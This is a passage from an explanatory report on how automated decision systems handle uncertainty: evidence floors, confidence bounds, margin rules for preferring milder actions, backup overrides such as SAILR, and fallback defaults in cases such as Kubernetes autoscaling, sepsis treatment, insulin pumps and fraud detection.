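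The other burden is writing down g. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) object that such safety information is specific to each task and is harder to supply for complicated tasks, where guarantees would be most useful. This objection is fair for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but it has less force for a server or an insulin pump, where the harms worth preventing are few and well known.

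### Limiting how many groups end up worse off

A policy can improve the average result while harming some people. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, give an example with two groups of equal size. Compared with the baseline, one policy raises group A's result by 4 points and lowers group B's by 2. Another raises both groups' results by 1 point. Both policies improve the average by 1 point, so a bound on the average cannot distinguish them. Jia and colleagues therefore define average conditional risk as the share of the population in groups whose expected result is worse under the new policy than under the baseline. This risk is 50% for the first policy and zero for the second.

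Nobody knows the true effect in each group, so the method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible effects, and updates it with the data. For each group and each possible decision, it then calculates the probability that the decision is worse than the baseline's. The method chooses the policy with the highest expected benefit, subject to

sum over groups of (share of population × probability that the new decision is worse) ≤ ε

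Another of their examples has two groups and a baseline of treating nobody. The expected gain from treatment is 10 in one group, with a standard deviation of 10, and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If gains follow a normal distribution, the probability of harm is 16% in the first group and under 0.1% in the second. With equal groups and ε at 5%, treating the first group would raise the average probability of harm to about 8%, so the method treats only the second. The average expected gain is then 0.5, compared with 5.5 if both groups were treated. That is a large loss if total benefit is what matters, but Jia and colleagues recommend the constraint for cases where avoiding harm to subgroups is crucial.

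The limit applies to the number of people in harmed groups. It doesn't account for the size of their losses unless the designers count only losses above a threshold. Because the limit is an average across the population, a group that makes up 5% of the population could be certain to lose at ε = 5%, provided the policy didn't affect anyone else.

In simulations with 50 to 500 cases, the constraint lowered the share of people in harmed groups. A limit of around 5% also produced better average results than no limit, especially when there were few cases and outcomes were noisy. Without a limit, the learned policy changed the baseline for groups whose apparent benefit was only noise.

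Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to score the security of regions in South Vietnam. The version introduced in 1969 used fixed decision tables to combine 169 indicators into a score from 1 to 5. Air Force commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets, and regions with low scores were a higher priority for air strikes. Dell and Querubin found in 2018 that the strikes were largely counterproductive and increased insurgent activity. Jia and colleagues used only data available by January 1970 to see whether better tables could have been learned at the time.

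The old system always gave the same score to regions with the same inputs, so the estimates had to rely on regions with different inputs and on assumptions about how smoothly the effects vary. The table shows what happened to regions with an original score of 2 or 3 when the goal was regional safety.

| Limit on risk (ε) | Regions scored 2 | Regions scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All raised by one | All raised by one |
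| 10% | 46.5% raised, the rest unchanged | 94.5% raised, the rest unchanged |
| 1% | 13.8% raised, the rest unchanged | 1.4% raised, 3.4% lowered, the rest unchanged |

A stricter limit kept more of the old scores. This was conservative only in the sense of staying close to the existing policy, which was itself disruptive because the scores were used to send aircraft to bomb villages. With the 1% limit, 86% of the regions scored 2 would have kept their place on the priority list. Some regions scored 3 would have moved up the list, partly because the tables had to be consistent, meaning that a better input could never lower the final score.

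These results are model estimates, since nobody can rerun the war with different scores. They also depend on the prior. In a simulation with the same lack of overlap, a smoother prior extrapolated further from the data and put more people in harmed groups.

### A range that narrows with history

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, routinely applies a rule of this kind. It runs programs in units called pods, each with a reserved amount of processor time and memory. An add-on, the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, adjusts these reservations. In its default mode, it does so by evicting the pod, a disruptive action that shuts the pod down so a replacement can start with the new reservation.

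Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes a target, a lower bound and an upper bound that the autoscaler calculates from past use. The bounds serve as the eviction thresholds, according to Kubernetes' *Components*. A reservation that is somewhat off target but within the bounds does not justify immediate eviction.

The range is wider for pods with a short history. *K8s Vertical Pod Autoscaler's Algorithm* gives the factor by which the autoscaler multiplies each bound:

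(1 + multiplier / confidence)^exponent

"Confidence" is either the number of days between the first and last measurement or the number of measurements divided by 1,440 (one per minute for a day), whichever is smaller. A pod that has existed for 30 days but has only 1,440 measurements counts as having one day of history. In the project's code, the multiplier and exponent are 1 and 1 for the upper bound, and 0.001 and −2 for the lower bound.

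| History | Upper bound multiplied by | Lower bound multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 289 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 2 | 0.998 |
| 30 days | 1.03 | 0.9999 |

Suppose a pod has reserved 1.5 processor cores and the upper bound before adjustment is 1 core. After one day the adjusted bound is 2 cores, so the pod stays. After two days the bound has fallen to 1.5 cores, the amount reserved, and beyond that point the autoscaler can evict the pod to free the unused capacity. After 30 days the bound is 1.03 cores.

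A pod with too little capacity gets much less protection from eviction. If it has reserved 0.3 cores and the unadjusted lower bound is 0.4, the adjusted bound is 0.24 after five minutes. After half an hour it is 0.36, which is above the reservation and already permits eviction. The different constants make sense because wasting half a core costs money, while giving a program too little capacity can slow it down or crash it.

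Erratic use also widens the range. The engineer 川井 (2023) found this a nuisance when preparing a demonstration because the autoscaler reacted too slowly, but considered it reasonable for real workloads.

The multiplier behind this range is a rule of thumb, and nothing in the formula implies that a bound holds at any particular rate, such as 95% of the time. The range also mostly just delays evictions. Gardener's *shoot pod autoscaling best practices*, a guide from a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, notes that the autoscaler may evict even pods inside the range after a grace period. A newer mode changes a running pod's reservations without ever evicting it, which removes much of the need for the rule.

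### How a bound can fail more often than promised

A 95% bound has a 5% failure rate if it is calculated once, for one action chosen in advance, but automated systems tend to recalculate it after every new case. Suppose restarting causes harm slightly more than 5% of the time, and the system permanently approves restarts as soon as the exact upper bound drops below 5%. If the system checks the bound only after 59 cases, the chance of a wrong approval is just under 5%. If it also checks after 93, 124 and 153 cases, the chance rises to about 10.6%, and it keeps rising with further checks.

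The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted failure rate among the planned looks. With four looks at 1.25% each, the system would need 86 clean cases instead of 59 before it could first act. Statisticians have also developed bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them, but they are wider at any given moment.

Choosing among many candidates causes a similar problem. If 20 different actions each cause harm 5% of the time and each is tested on 59 independent cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no harm. A system that searches for the action with the best bound will tend to pick that one. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 actions raises the requirement to 117 cases without harm for each action, which is practical because it is only about twice as many.

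A Seldonian algorithm avoids the problem by testing one candidate on records that were not used to choose it. This protection is lost if an engineer sees "no solution found" and keeps adjusting the candidate and retesting on the same records until a version passes.

Many neural network systems have no formula for the bound, so their designers train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Naming a digit correctly earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and asking for help always earned 0.25. They then showed the trained system pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. A policy relying on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time.

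The most cautious policy repeatedly drew 20 networks from a large collection and improved its choices against whichever network predicted the worst result. It asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the pictures of letters. It asked on only 2% of ordinary digits, so it made few unnecessary requests where the data were good. But it still guessed a digit for 11% of the clothing pictures. Networks trained on the same examples can make the same mistake, and the method then registers no uncertainty.

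Those figures come from treating each picture as a separate problem. When the researchers optimized one policy for all the pictures together, requests for help fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters. A network may give a pessimistic estimate for one picture and an optimistic one for the next, so even the worst network looked fairly harmless on average. Disagreement among networks can make a system more careful, but nobody can estimate the system's failure rate without checking it on comparable unfamiliar cases.

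All these bounds assume that future cases resemble past ones. Sixty clean restarts under last year's software guarantee nothing about this year's. Kubernetes gives recent measurements more weight for this reason, but its confidence figure keeps growing as the history gets longer. If a measurement's weight halves every day, the last two days carry three quarters of the weight, yet the multiplier for a month-old pod still reflects all thirty days. The range can therefore be narrow just after a program's behaviour has changed, when the estimate is least reliable.

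### When choosing by the lower bound is optimal

Some learning methods use bounds to rank actions as well as to block some of them. They choose the action with the highest lower bound on its benefit, an approach known as pessimism. Suppose each action's estimated benefit lies within a known margin of its true benefit. The chosen action is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. That bound is at most two margins below the best action's true benefit. So the chosen action's benefit falls below the best action's by at most twice the best action's margin, however poor the data on the others.

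Choosing by the plain estimate doesn't give this protection. The possible loss then also includes the margin of the chosen action, which may have been tried only a few times and happened to go well. Suppose the margin is 2 minutes for restarting and 15 for replacing, and restarting is actually best. Choosing pessimistically loses at most 4 minutes, while choosing by the plain estimate could lose up to 17.

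Jin, Yang and Wang proved a version of this result for sequences of decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). The loss depends only on how well the records cover the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that when the records come from a near-expert, the loss can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases rather than to its square root. Pessimism therefore works best when the people who produced the records already took the right action most of the time.

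If replacing is truly best, the same argument allows a loss of 30 minutes, which is no protection. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao and colleagues, 2021) examines such cases. It shows that, for a single decision based on fixed data, ranking actions by lower bounds, plain estimates or even upper bounds is equally good by the usual worst-case standard, up to constant factors. It also proves that no method can come close to the best possible result in every problem, because any method that does so in one problem does far worse in another. Ranking by lower bounds does best under a different standard, which counts a loss less heavily when the value of the best action was hard to predict from the data.

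Whether that standard is right depends on the stakes. It suits a hospital that considers a new harm worse than a missed improvement, but not a situation like the one in Manski's COVID-19 example.

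## Choosing the milder action when scores are close

An action can have plenty of support and a tight confidence bound, yet be only slightly better than a gentler one. A margin rule deals with this in three steps:

1. Find the action with the best score.
2. Keep every action whose score is within a set margin of the best.
3. Take the least disruptive action that remains.

For the unresponsive server, the predicted outages were 10 minutes for replacing it, 11 for restarting it and 14 for waiting. With a margin of 2 minutes, the system rules out waiting and restarts the server, because restarting is milder than replacing. It would make the same choice with 4,000 past cases of each action. With a margin of 4 minutes, waiting would also be close enough to the best score, and the system would choose it as the mildest action.

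The rule has to compare each action with the best one, not with the next more disruptive one. Suppose the margin is 3 minutes and the system steps down to the next milder action whenever the two are within that margin. It would go from replacing, the best action, to restarting, which is 1 minute worse, and then to waiting, which is 3 minutes worse than restarting. The system would then have chosen an action 4 minutes worse than the best one, which is outside the margin.

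A margin can also interact badly with an evidence floor, because removing an action the system would not have taken can change its choice. With a margin of 3 minutes and no floor, the system restarts the server. If a floor of 20 first rules out replacing it, restarting becomes the best remaining action, and the system waits because waiting is within 3 minutes of restarting. Designers can avoid this by applying the margin before the floor, but then four lucky replacements could determine which milder actions qualify.

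### Costs the score leaves out

One reason for a margin is that the score may leave out things that matter. Predicted outage, for example, doesn't include the extra labour and data risk of replacing rather than restarting. If the operator considers these as bad as 2 minutes of outage, the margin should be 2 minutes, so that the system replaces only when doing so is predicted to save more than that.

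*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical version of the problem. Researchers often score treatments by survival alone because it is a clear, easily measured goal. Several doses of a drug may then score about the same, although the largest could have severe side effects.

A single margin may not suit every pair of actions. Suppose the hidden harm from restarting is equivalent to half a minute more than that from waiting, and the hidden harm from replacing is equivalent to 4 minutes more than that from restarting. With a 4-minute margin, the system waits, although restarting would save 3 minutes and add only half a minute of hidden harm. Adding the hidden harm to the scores gives 14 minutes for waiting, 11.5 for restarting and 14.5 for replacing, so restarting is best. A margin is therefore a substitute for a better score, useful mainly when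 nobody can estimate each action's hidden harm.

### Leads that may be noise

The other reason is that the best score may be ahead by chance. Suppose the standard error of the difference between replacing and restarting is 3 minutes. With a normal approximation and a flat prior, which treats all true differences as equally likely beforehand, if replacing leads by 1 minute, the probability that it is truly better is only about 63%. A 95% probability would require a lead of about 4.9 minutes.

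That alone doesn't justify restarting. Under the same assumptions, replacing still saves 1 minute on average, so a system that cares only about outage should take the 63% bet. The argument works better if there is reason to doubt large differences. Suppose experience with similar faults suggests that the true difference is usually small, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 minute. Combining this with the observed lead shrinks the expected saving to

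1 × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1 minutes

A six-second lead is not worth even a small hidden drawback. With 100 times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.3 minutes, and a 1-minute lead would shrink only to 0.92 minutes. So a margin that guards against noise should get smaller as data accumulate, while a margin for hidden drawbacks should stay the same.

Picking the best of several noisy scores also tends to make the chosen action look better than it is. Suppose three actions would each cause 12 minutes of outage, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Each prediction is right on average, but the lowest of the three averages about 9.5 minutes, because the system picks the action whose error happens to be lowest. With ten actions, the lowest prediction averages about 7.4 minutes.

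This bias tends to favour disruptive actions, since they usually have the fewest records and therefore the noisiest scores. Suppose restarting and replacing a server both take 12 minutes, but the prediction for restarting is exact while the one for replacing has an error of 3 minutes. Replacing will look faster half the time, and in those cases it will look 2.4 minutes faster on average. With no margin, the system would replace half of these servers without saving any time. A 2-minute margin reduces the share replaced to about a quarter, and a 5-minute margin to about 5%.

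### Letting the data set the margin

In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) developed two ways of choosing which treatments to keep. One calculates a confidence range for each treatment's result and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It therefore drops only treatments that are significantly worse.

Shorter outages are better, so the benchmark is the smallest upper limit among the actions' ranges. In the server example, the ranges were 13 to 15 minutes for waiting and 10.5 to 11.5 for the steady restarts. If replacing has a standard error of 3 minutes, its range is about 4 to 16. The benchmark is then 11.5 minutes. Replacing might beat that but waiting would not, so the system rules out waiting and chooses restarting, which is milder than replacing. With the erratic restarts, whose range was 3.4 to 18.6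 minutes, the benchmark rises to 15. No action is ruled out, so the system chooses the mildest, which is waiting.

The method guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, the set includes a best treatment, but the mildest treatment in the set may still be a poor choice. A treatment with few past cases has a wide range, which makes it hard to exclude. If it is also the mildest in the set, a system that always takes the mildest option will choose it because so little is known about it.

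In a simulation with 10,000 training patients and four treatments, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for some patients, and treatment 3 was best for the rest. With a linear model, the method's set contained exactly the tied pair for 81% of the first group and treatment 3 alone for everyone in the second. With a random forest, a more flexible kind of model, these figures fell to 31% and 18%, and the sets contained 2.6 of the four treatments on average. The forest's sets always included a best treatment, compared with 97% of the linear model's, so a method can meet its guarantee by ruling out very little.

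The other method calculates an explicit margin. It treats a separate policy's recommendations for a set of patients as their best treatments, and measures how far each recommendation's predicted result falls short of the best alternative's. The margin is set so that 90% of these shortfalls fall within it. Because the recommendations may be wrong, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues can replace a share of them with random treatments, which widens the margin, but they can't prove that any particular share is enough.

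They applied this method to 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in vitro fertilization, with six dose levels and the number of ovarian follicles as the score. When they narrowed the margin, the high doses dropped out first and the middle doses remained. Most patients still had several acceptable doses. Choosing the lowest of these could reduce the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation, a complication that the score does not measure.

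A second application used 32,480 accident records to study when to give a massive blood transfusion. The confidence-range method left both options open for 15% of new patients. Estimated survival was similar for all the methods and close to what doctors had achieved, so this application provides no evidence that the margin saved lives. Both applications used past records, and no doctor treated a patient with either method.

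### How small losses add up

A margin that looks harmless for one decision can be expensive in a sequence. If each step gives up m compared with the best action, the total loss with a discount of γ can reach

m + γm + γ²m + … = m / (1 − γ)

Tang and colleagues prove that a policy loses at most m/(1 − γ) in total when every allowed action is within m of the best. With m = 0.02 and a discount γ of 0.95, that limit is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the best policy earns 1 in total, a margin of 2% of that amount at each step can reduce the total by 40%. Limiting the total loss to 0.02 would require a margin of 0.001 per step. The actual loss will be smaller if the milder action is often just as good.

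They prefer to set the margin as a percentage of the value still achievable, because a fixed loss matters more to a sick patient than to a healthy one. If the best possible value in the current state is V*, a 5% margin requires a value of at least 0.95 × V* from that state onward. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because the usual prediction for an action assumes perfect decisions afterwards, whereas a doctor with several permitted treatments may pick the worst one at every later step.

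Tang and colleagues' "near-greedy" rule therefore scores each action on the assumption that every later choice will be the worst one permitted. Their algorithm learns these scores from experience:

1. After each step, list the actions in the new state whose current scores are within the margin.
2. Update the previous action's score using the reward and the worst score on that list.
3. If the list is empty, use the best available score instead.

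The rule provably converges to a unique set of permitted actions that stays within the margin, provided that rewards are never negative and no state can occur twice. The second condition rules out loops, which can prevent convergence. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and could step back first. With a discount of 0.9, going back and returning delays the reward by two steps and reduces it to 0.81, which is within a 20% margin. But if stepping back is always permitted, the agent might do it forever and earn nothing, so the rule has to forbid it. Once it is forbidden, a single step back is within the margin again, so the set of permitted actions never settles. The same problem arises when a system can always restart a failing server one more time.

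In a simulation of a frozen lake, where a character must reach a goal without falling into the water, the near-greedy rule found several routes and stayed within its margin. Checking each action separately permitted slightly more actions but exceeded the margin when it was set below 4%. With margins of 90% or more, it permitted policies worth less than a tenth of the best. On a task with loops, the near-greedy algorithm worked with margins up to 10% but did not converge at 20%.

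### Leaving the final choice to a person

Tang and colleagues then applied the rule to records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy could recommend one of 25 treatments, each pairing one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). An evidence floor limited it to treatments that doctors had given at least five times in a comparable state. Survival scored 100 and death −100.

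With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because the choice of treatment matters less for them. The researchers used two standard methods to estimate the value of choosing mostly at random among the acceptable treatments.

| Policy | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single best treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
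| Any treatment within 5% | 84.3 | 89.7 |

So the freedom to choose lowered the score by about 8% by one estimate and 3% by the other. The doctors' actual result was 73.1, but this comparison doesn't show that either policy would beat them. Taken at face value, a score of 91.6 means that about 4% of patients would die instead of the actual 14%, which is hard to believe. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such estimates and say their main aim was to find reasonable groups of similar treatments.

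One of those groups found that its policy sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The group suggests that some patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. An automatic rule that chose the mildest action would have withheld treatment from these patients. The group therefore leaves the decision to a clinician, who can see that the two options are not interchangeable and can also consider side effects and the patient's wishes.

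In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this division of labour helps. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a ten-by-ten map and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. A learned policy scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only tiles whose scores were within a set margin of the best. At the minimum margin, the policy effectively determined every move, and at the maximum, the player could choose any burning tile.

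The best margins were between 0.08 and 0.12 on a scale where the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Players with these margins did 29.65% better than players without help, and 2.31% better than the policy on its own. The policy was far better than unaided players, so most of the benefit came from ruling out bad moves. The smaller gain over the policy suggests that people could sometimes choose better than the policy among the close options. That gain may be somewhat inflated, because Straitouri and colleagues used the same games to choose the best of many margins and to measure its gain, so they were again picking the highest of several noisy scores.

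One proposed algorithm finds a good margin by trial. It tests the middle of each half of the possible range, discards ranges that do clearly worse, and divides the rest in half again. This is fine for a game, but a hospital couldn't try out margins that might harm patients.

### Overriding actions that are riskier than a backup

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes SAILR, a system that decides when a backup policy should take over from a robot that is still learning. SAILR estimates the risk of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes its proposed action and the backup controls it from then on. It compares this with the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The backup takes over if the first risk exceeds the second by more than a set margin.

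Suppose the backup's risk is 2% and the threshold is 8 percentage points. SAILR allows an action with a 7% risk and overrides one with a 12% risk. The threshold is the extra risk that the system tolerates, so raising it makes the system less cautious, whereas a larger margin in the server rule makes the system more cautious.

SAILR compares risks because a fixed limit works badly once the robot is in danger. If even the backup has a 60% chance of failing, a 10% limit would block an action that lowers the risk to 50%, but SAILR would allow it.

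The system also teaches the robot to manage without the backup. Whenever the backup takes over, the learning algorithm records a penalty and treats the attempt as finished, so the robot learns to avoid actions that trigger an override. Wagener and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots:

- A point-shaped robot earned rewards for following a circle at speed but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. Its backup was to brake. All three versions of SAILR beat the standard methods on reward, on safety after training and on the number of violations during training.
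- A running robot called the half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the standard methods, and performed about as well afterwards as one of the best of them.

A simpler override rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation while the half-cheetah was training. But the robot was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the override. They think that in some states every available action triggered an override, so the robot could not learn an acceptable alternative. Robots trained with versions that looked 16 steps ahead were safe without the override.

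SAILR's theoretical guarantee shows how quickly small allowances accumulate. The total risk is at most the backup's estimated risk plus

(threshold + estimation slack) / (1 − γ)

where the slack allows for estimates that are too optimistic. Some of the experiments used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 with a discount of 0.99, which gives limits of 8 and 20 on the added risk even with no slack. Since a probability can't be above 1, the guarantee says nothing in those cases, and the support for these thresholds comes from the simulations. Guaranteeing at most 5 percentage points of added risk would require a threshold of 0.0005 or less.

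The override also depends on good risk estimates. One version of SAILR used two neural networks for each estimate, taking the higher risk for the proposed action and the lower risk for the backup, to counter the bias towards errors that favour the proposed action. Another version used a model that set the robot's mass at half its true value. When this model counted only actual boundary crossings as harmful, violations accumulated during training. Counting a close approach as partly harmful made violations far rarer because the system intervened earlier.

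### When the margin is misleading

A margin of 0.1 means little unless the scores have a consistent scale. Straitouri and colleagues rescale the scores at every step so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For the server, replacing gets 1, restarting 0.75 and waiting 0, so a margin of 0.1 allows only replacing. If the designers add a fourth action that takes 110 minutes, restarting rises to 0.99 and waiting to 0.96. The same margin now also allows restarting and waiting, so a system that takes the mildest allowed action would wait, even though the original predictions have not changed.

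The size of a percentage margin depends on where the scoring scale puts zero. In the sepsis task, a patient whose best possible score is 90 has a 5% margin of 4.5 points. If the researchers had scored death as 0 and survival as 200, the same patient's best score would be 190 and the margin 9.5 points. For a patient whose best possible score is −20, a 5% margin requires a score of at least −19, which no treatment can reach. Tang and colleagues' algorithm uses the best available score when it updates from such states. Negative scores belong to patients who will probably die even with the best treatment, so the margin doesn't work for the sickest patients.

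Ranking actions from mild to disruptive can also be difficult. Hormone doses have a natural order, but sepsis treatments vary in both fluid and vasopressor dose, and it isn't obvious whether more fluid with less vasopressor is milder than the reverse. The order can also depend on the situation. Restarting a server is milder than replacing it if the running programs save their work regularly, but perhaps not if a restart would destroy a week of unsaved calculations that staff could copy to another machine before replacing the server.

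Finally, a margin can hide a decision about how much harm is acceptable. In the sepsis task, a score of 90 corresponds to a 5% risk of death, ignoring the small effect of discounting. A 5% margin allows the score to fall to 85.5, which corresponds to a risk of 7.25%. Two treatments would count as nearly equivalent even if one led to an extra death for every 44 patients. Some patients might accept that risk to avoid a severe side effect, but they couldn't tell from "5%" that this is the choice. Designers can make the choice clear by stating the margin in deaths, minutes or lost files and asking the people affected whether the milder action is worth that much.

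## What the system does when it may not act

Evidence floors, confidence bounds and margins only rule actions out. Something still has to happen to the case, and the designers have to choose it in advance. There are five main options, which would work like this for the unresponsive server:

| Default | For the server | What it needs | Harm it can let continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave the machine alone | A problem that often clears up by itself | The outage, for as long as the machine stays stuck |
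| Keep the last setting | Keep sending it the same share of work | A recent setting and stable conditions | Requests keep going to a machine that cannot answer |
| Follow the old rules | Restart after 10 minutes, replace after 30 | Rules that staff still maintain and whose results they know | Every mistake the old rules already make |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | Send it no new work | A step that limits the damage and a reliable way to undo it | Programs already on the machine stay down |
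| Ask a person | Page the engineer on duty | Somebody with the time and information to decide | The outage, until the engineer answers |

The first two differ most for a device that is always running. An insulin pump that keeps its last setting continues to deliver insulin, but one that does nothing stops delivering it, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long.

Old rules have the advantage of a track record. Microsoft's learned policy for failed servers falls back on the company's old rules, and SPIBB copies the baseline wherever cases are rare. But a track record only helps if the rules cover the case, and a rule written for last year's hardware may be as untested on a new machine as the learned policy.

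Asking a person takes time. In the server example, waiting leads to an average outage of 14 minutes and restarting to 11. If the time the engineer takes to answer adds to the outage, asking for permission to restart is better than waiting only if the answer comes within three minutes. A slower answer is worthwhile only if the engineer knows something that the records don't show.

Designers can also combine defaults. For example, the system could immediately stop sending new work to the server, page an engineer, and follow the old rules if nobody answers within ten minutes.

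### Technical faults and thin evidence

A system may also be unable to act because something has broken. Designers can prepare for this, as they did with Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each of whom took part for 70 days. Twice a day, a learned policy decided whether to send a prompt before the participant's usual brushing time. Every morning it drew up a new 70-day schedule of prompts, which was downloaded when the participant opened the app.

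The researchers had registered the method in advance, and improvised changes would have made the trial hard to replicate. They therefore prepared three fallbacks:

1. If the app could not get the newest schedule, it followed the last one it had received.
2. If the service could not build a schedule from the policy, it built one by chance, giving each prompt a 50% probability.
3. If data for the weekly policy update were missing or malformed, the service stored the record but left it out of the update.

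The trial needed all three:

| Fault | Days affected | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service went down | Two in November, two in January | 23 in November, 24 in January | Last schedule |
| The service could not read its database | One each in October, November and February | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts by chance |
| Data on app use did not arrive | Six in November, two in December | 1 each time | Record left out of update |

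Trella and colleagues consider the fallbacks worth the effort because they let the trial continue without improvised changes. They did not measure whether the fallbacks improved participants' brushing. The fallbacks also did not prevent an engineering problem that made the system save seven participants' data incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave that data out of the analysis.

Sending prompts at random is reasonable when a needless prompt takes only a moment's attention. It also means the probability of each action is known, which makes the records easier to analyse later. Applying the same default to server restarts would interrupt half the machines for no reason.

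None of these faults was related to a lack of evidence. Oralytics addressed that problem separately by learning one policy from all participants' data, so a new participant's prompts did not depend only on that person's few records.

After a technical fault, the policy itself may still be sound, with only a connection or some data missing. The previous day's output, or a simpler model that doesn't use the missing data, can then be a good substitute. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes fallbacks of this kind at Trustly, a payment company that checks transfers for fraud using data from customers' banks. If a bank's data are unavailable, the system switches to a model trained without them. If the main model responds too slowly, the system can try it again. If every model service is down, a small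 model built into the payment software takes over.

The company can test these substitutes before it needs them. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary substitute was about 9% on a measure that combines how many frauds a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The gap was 58% for the small built-in model, but that model handled less than 0.00001% of the volume. The figures come from the company's own staff, who do not report how much fraud got through during failures.

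Retrying also has a time limit. In an example from Polleti and colleagues, the system must answer within 300 milliseconds and waits 100 milliseconds for each attempt, so three failed attempts leave no time for a substitute. The system can avoid this by running the substitute alongside the main model, which takes more computing power but may be worth it for large payments.

A system can be running normally and still have too little evidence for its recommendation. Repeating yesterday's recommendation to replace a server doesn't help if it rested on the same four cases. Sharma (2026), in *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization*, proposes a fallback for this situation in chip design. A learned model ranks small design changes that might reduce a chip's power use. The system switches to a fixed ranking method if several versions of the model disagree strongly, if the inputs fall outside the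 model's calibrated range, or if calibration checks fail.

In the system Sharma designed, standard engineering software checks every change, whichever method suggested it. If the changes cause damage that the system cannot repair within set limits, it discards the whole round and returns to the original design. A poor fallback ranking would therefore mostly waste computing time. Sharma has not yet reported results from a trained model.

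To end a fallback, somebody has to repair the technical fault that caused it or, if the cause was thin evidence, collect more cases. If the logs don't record the cause, engineers may collect data when the problem is in the network.

### Automated insulin delivery

The MiniMed 780G is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes aged seven and over, according to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US. In automated mode, the pump adjusts background insulin every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. It can also give extra doses when glucose stays too high, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*.

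The pump cannot start in this mode. Medtronic's *Setting up the SmartGuard™ feature* requires a 48-hour warm-up, during which the pump collects data for the automation. The warm-up begins at the first midnight after the pump starts delivering insulin, so that the data cover two complete days. Somebody who starts the pump at 9 a.m. on Monday must wait until midnight at the end of Wednesday, 63 hours later. Like Google Cloud's 90 days, the warm-up sets the minimum evidence as a length of time. It doesn't guarantee that the two days were typical, since the user might have been ill or unusually active.

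Automated mode cannot start until there is a sensor and the user has entered a blood glucose reading, although the warm-up can run without a sensor. Medtronic's *SmartGuard Checklist* lists further conditions that block automated mode, such as a dose still in progress or suspended insulin delivery. These conditions concern the pump's current state, so they apply even when there is a long history.

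If the pump and sensor have not communicated for 30 minutes, an alert appears. MiniMed says in its technical guide that this alert may escalate to a siren if the user doesn't clear it within ten minutes. The siren may therefore sound 40 minutes after contact is lost, by which time the system would normally have made eight adjustments, one every five minutes.

Without readings, the pump has no current data for adjusting the dose. A fixed rate of background insulin is an obvious default, and the FDA lists delivery at selectable rates among the pump's functions. A fixed rate avoids the danger of stopping insulin, but it cannot respond to a meal, exercise or illness. Suppose a person normally needs 1 unit per hour but only 0.4 after exercise. Three hours at the normal rate would deliver 1.8 units too much and could push blood glucose dangerously low. A lower rate would reduce that risk but leave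 the person with too little insulin when they had not exercised. Any fixed rate becomes less suitable the longer the sensor is out of action, so this default also depends on somebody noticing an alert.

### Small steps that expire

In network defence, the system can often do something between waiting and cutting a device off. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, proposes a series of such steps for networks of connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and hospital monitors. A learned model estimates how suspicious a device's traffic is. A separate controller combines this estimate with the device's importance and local policy, then chooses from a list of approved responses:

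| Response | When the controller uses it | Extra rule for critical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: collect more data, let traffic through | Weak signs of a problem | None stated |
| Alert an administrator | Signs strong enough for an alert under local policy | Consult a person before any disruption where required |
| Slow the traffic temporarily | Moderate or high risk | Narrower limits for a shorter time |
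| Block the traffic temporarily | High confidence, normally on a non-critical device | Higher confidence or a person's approval |
| Request isolation from the network | Strong signs that an attacker controls the device, or repeated severe events | A person's approval preferred or required |

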